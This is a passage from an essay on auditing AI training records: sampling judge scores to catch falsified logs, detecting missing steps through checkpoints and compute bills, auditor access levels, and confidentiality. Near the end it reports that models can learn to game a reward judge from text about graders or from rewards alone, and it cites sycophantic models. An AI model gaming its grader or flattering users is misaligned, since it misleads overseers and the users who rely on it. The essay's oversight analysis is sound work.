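A log that nobody has altered can still be false. A bug might make the code store one prompt and send the judge another, or a developer might record false scores from the start. To check for this, an auditor can run a random sample of records through the archived judge and compare the new scores with the logged ones.

If a share $p$ of the records is false, the chance that a random sample of $n$ records contains none of them is $(1-p)^n$. When 1% are false, a sample of 299 gives

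$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

so the auditor has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one. This is true whether the log has a million records or a billion. To have the same chance of catching false records that make up only 0.1% of the log, the auditor would need a sample of 2,995.

The EU safety report must include at least five random samples from each relevant model evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples are meant to help readers interpret the results and would be a poor check for false records. If 1% of the records were false, five samples would include at least one false record only 4.9% of the time.

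The auditor should choose the sample after the developer has sent the hashes, and the developer shouldn't be able to predict the choice. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could make sure that only the sampled records were accurate.

Random sampling is poor at finding a few important changes. In Yue and Vance's experiment, 11 wrong verdicts were enough to change the policy's behavior. If a developer falsified that many records out of 8.19 million, a random sample of 299 would miss all of them 99.96% of the time. If all 11 were in one category of 1,000 records and the auditor suspected that category, a random sample of 299 from it would catch at least one about 98% of the time. Part of the sample should therefore come from places where a problem is more likely, such as the highest-scoring rollouts or the steps just before a behavior became common.

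The comparison is harder when a judge doesn't always give the same answer the same score. Suppose a judge's scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of one point, and someone has raised 1% of the recorded scores by two points. A sample of 299 would contain about three false scores. But about seven honest scores would also be at least two points above the judge's average for that answer by chance, so the auditor couldn't pick out the false ones.

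A change to every score is easier to detect. If the auditor rescored each of the 299 records 20 times, the average difference between recorded and repeated scores would have a standard error of about 0.06 points, so an increase of 0.2 points throughout the log would be noticeable. The check would take 5,980 judgments, fewer than one training step uses in the hypothetical run.

To find rare changes, the auditor needs the judge's full reply. The auditor can feed the stored reply back to the judge, instead of having it write a new one, and calculate the probability it gives each token, including the score. This involves no random sampling, so any remaining differences come mainly from hardware and software. The auditor can measure those differences on records known to be honest and use them to set the tolerance. If the calculated and recorded scores for honest records never differ by more than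 0.02 points, a recorded score of 7.9 that comes out as 7.4 needs an explanation.

A developer could still pass this test by generating several genuine replies and keeping the one with the most convenient score, since every token would look plausible. Fixing the judge's random seeds before the run would make this harder.

### Records that nobody made

Checking hashes and samples can only reveal problems in records that exist. If a developer left 10 of 1,000 training steps out of the log, the hash chain would still be valid, and every sampled judgment could still match the archived judge's output.

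A simple check is to count the records. The hypothetical run should have 8,192,000 judgments, so if the log has 8,110,080, ten steps' worth are missing. But the developer also supplies the number of steps, so the auditor needs evidence from another source.

A cloud provider's bills or a data center's scheduling system can give auditors some evidence by showing how long each job used the chips. The EU documentation form already includes the total computation used for training, but developers can report it to the AI Office to as few as two significant figures, which is far too coarse to reveal a missing run. If a developer reports 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, rounding alone could hide 5 × 10²³. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token and six to train on it. For a policy with 100 billion parameters and rollouts of 2,000 tokens, the entire hypothetical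 run would take about 1.3 × 10²² operations, so the rounding could hide 38 such runs.

The auditor would therefore need a total for each job. Even then, a missing 1% of a run could look like time lost to a crash and restart.

Saved checkpoints allow a more precise test. The auditor can load one checkpoint, repeat the logged updates and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. If the developer made an unlogged update in between, the weights should differ by more than they would between two repetitions of the logged updates. Small numerical differences accumulate, so the test works best over short stretches. It also needs far more storage than the log. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a 100-billion-parameter policy is 200 gigabytes, about three times the size of the hypothetical run's entire basic log. Repeating an update exactly also requires additional data from the training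 algorithm. A developer could save a checkpoint every 50 steps and let the auditor choose which stretches to repeat.

Other documents can also reveal missing records. Chan suggests comparing a company's stated principles with its evaluations, advertisements and descriptions of training data. For instance, a company that tests its model for sycophancy probably intends the model to avoid it, so the AI Office could ask why the report lists no principle against sycophancy. If another company billed the developer for ten million calls to a judge model, those calls should appear in the developer's log.

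### Levels of access

An auditor doesn't always need the whole log. These levels run from least to most access, and each includes the earlier ones.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public summary | Test the named teachers and judges, if they are available | What role each model played |
| Confidential documents | Compare the developer's stated methods and principles with the model's behavior | Whether training followed the documents |
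| Queries to the archived judge | Measure the judge's biases on the auditor's own test answers | How the judge scored the actual rollouts |
| Sampled records | Check hashes and repeat judgments | Rare faults and missing records |
| Supervised on-site inspection | Search the full log, compare matched rollouts, re-score them and repeat training updates | Influences from teachers whose own training is secret |

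The third level is a useful compromise because auditors can test the judge while the developer keeps its prompt private. For example, an auditor could submit pairs of answers that differ only in flattery and learn whether the judge favors the flattering ones.

The Illinois General Assembly allows developers to restrict copying and note-taking during on-site inspections. That may work for a policy document, but eight million judgments are too many to read on a screen. The auditor needs to run searches and re-score rollouts inside the developer's systems, then leave with results such as counts and error rates. It would be sensible to agree beforehand on which results the auditor can take. The audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so the published version may show whether the auditor reviewed feedback records.

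### Objections to keeping or sharing records

Developers have good reason to protect their prompts and rubrics, since a competitor could easily copy them. Hash trees and on-site inspection reduce this risk by limiting what leaves the company. Ojewale and colleagues also propose signed references, which let one organization prove that a record exists without sharing its contents. None of these measures can stop an auditor from remembering a rubric they have read. The Illinois law bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, but its audit provisions don't stop an auditor from also working for a rival. A developer may want its contract with the auditor to cover this.

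Privacy is harder to reconcile with tracing. Some training prompts come from real conversations, and Ojewale and colleagues recommend that logs favor metadata over raw text. But an investigator can't re-score an answer from its metadata. The company could reasonably remove names and other personal details before training, so that the log holds the same edited text the policy was trained on. If a user asks the company to delete a conversation, it can delete the text and keep the hash, which leaves the chain intact. It should also record the date and reason, because an unexplained deletion looks the same as an attempt to hide something.

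Publishing a judge's instructions could also help later models learn to get high scores from it. The instructions would probably end up in pretraining data, and the experiments by Højmark and colleagues and by Marks and colleagues suggest that models can act on text about graders and reward models. This is a strong reason not to publish the prompts and rubrics of a judge that is still in use, but not a reason to withhold them from an auditor who keeps them confidential. Waiting to publish them until the judge is no longer in use would help less if its replacement used similar criteria. Even if the instructions stay secret, a policy can learn the judge's preferences from the rewards alone.

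When another company retires a judge, nobody else can re-run it. The developer can prepare by running a fixed set of answers through the judge many times while it is still available. An auditor could later look for a substitute that gives those answers similar scores, but similar scores don't guarantee similar effects on a policy, as Liu and colleagues found with two Qwen3-4B judges. It would be better if the judge's provider signed each reply together with the model version and a hash of the prompt. An auditor could then confirm that the judge gave the recorded score, but still couldn't test how it would have scored a different answer.

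Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. The log is cheap to store, and Ojewale and colleagues show that a developer can add basic logging to an existing training script with a few lines of code. Checkpoints, archived judges and staff time cost more, so a small developer might reasonably keep only the judge's version, the prompts, the rubrics and a sample of complete groups of rollouts. The Illinois audit requirement applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, and those companies can afford to keep much fuller records than the law requires. By comparison, the maximum penalty for a first violation of the law is $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

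Auditors need to test a model's behavior as well as read its training records. Users are affected by what a model does, and an auditor who only read Olmo 3's preference pairs would have missed its sycophancy. But tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include, and OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy before the April 2025 GPT-4o update. Tests also can't show a developer which reward, rubric or teacher to change. An auditor with limited time should probably start with tests, then use the records to investigate what they find.
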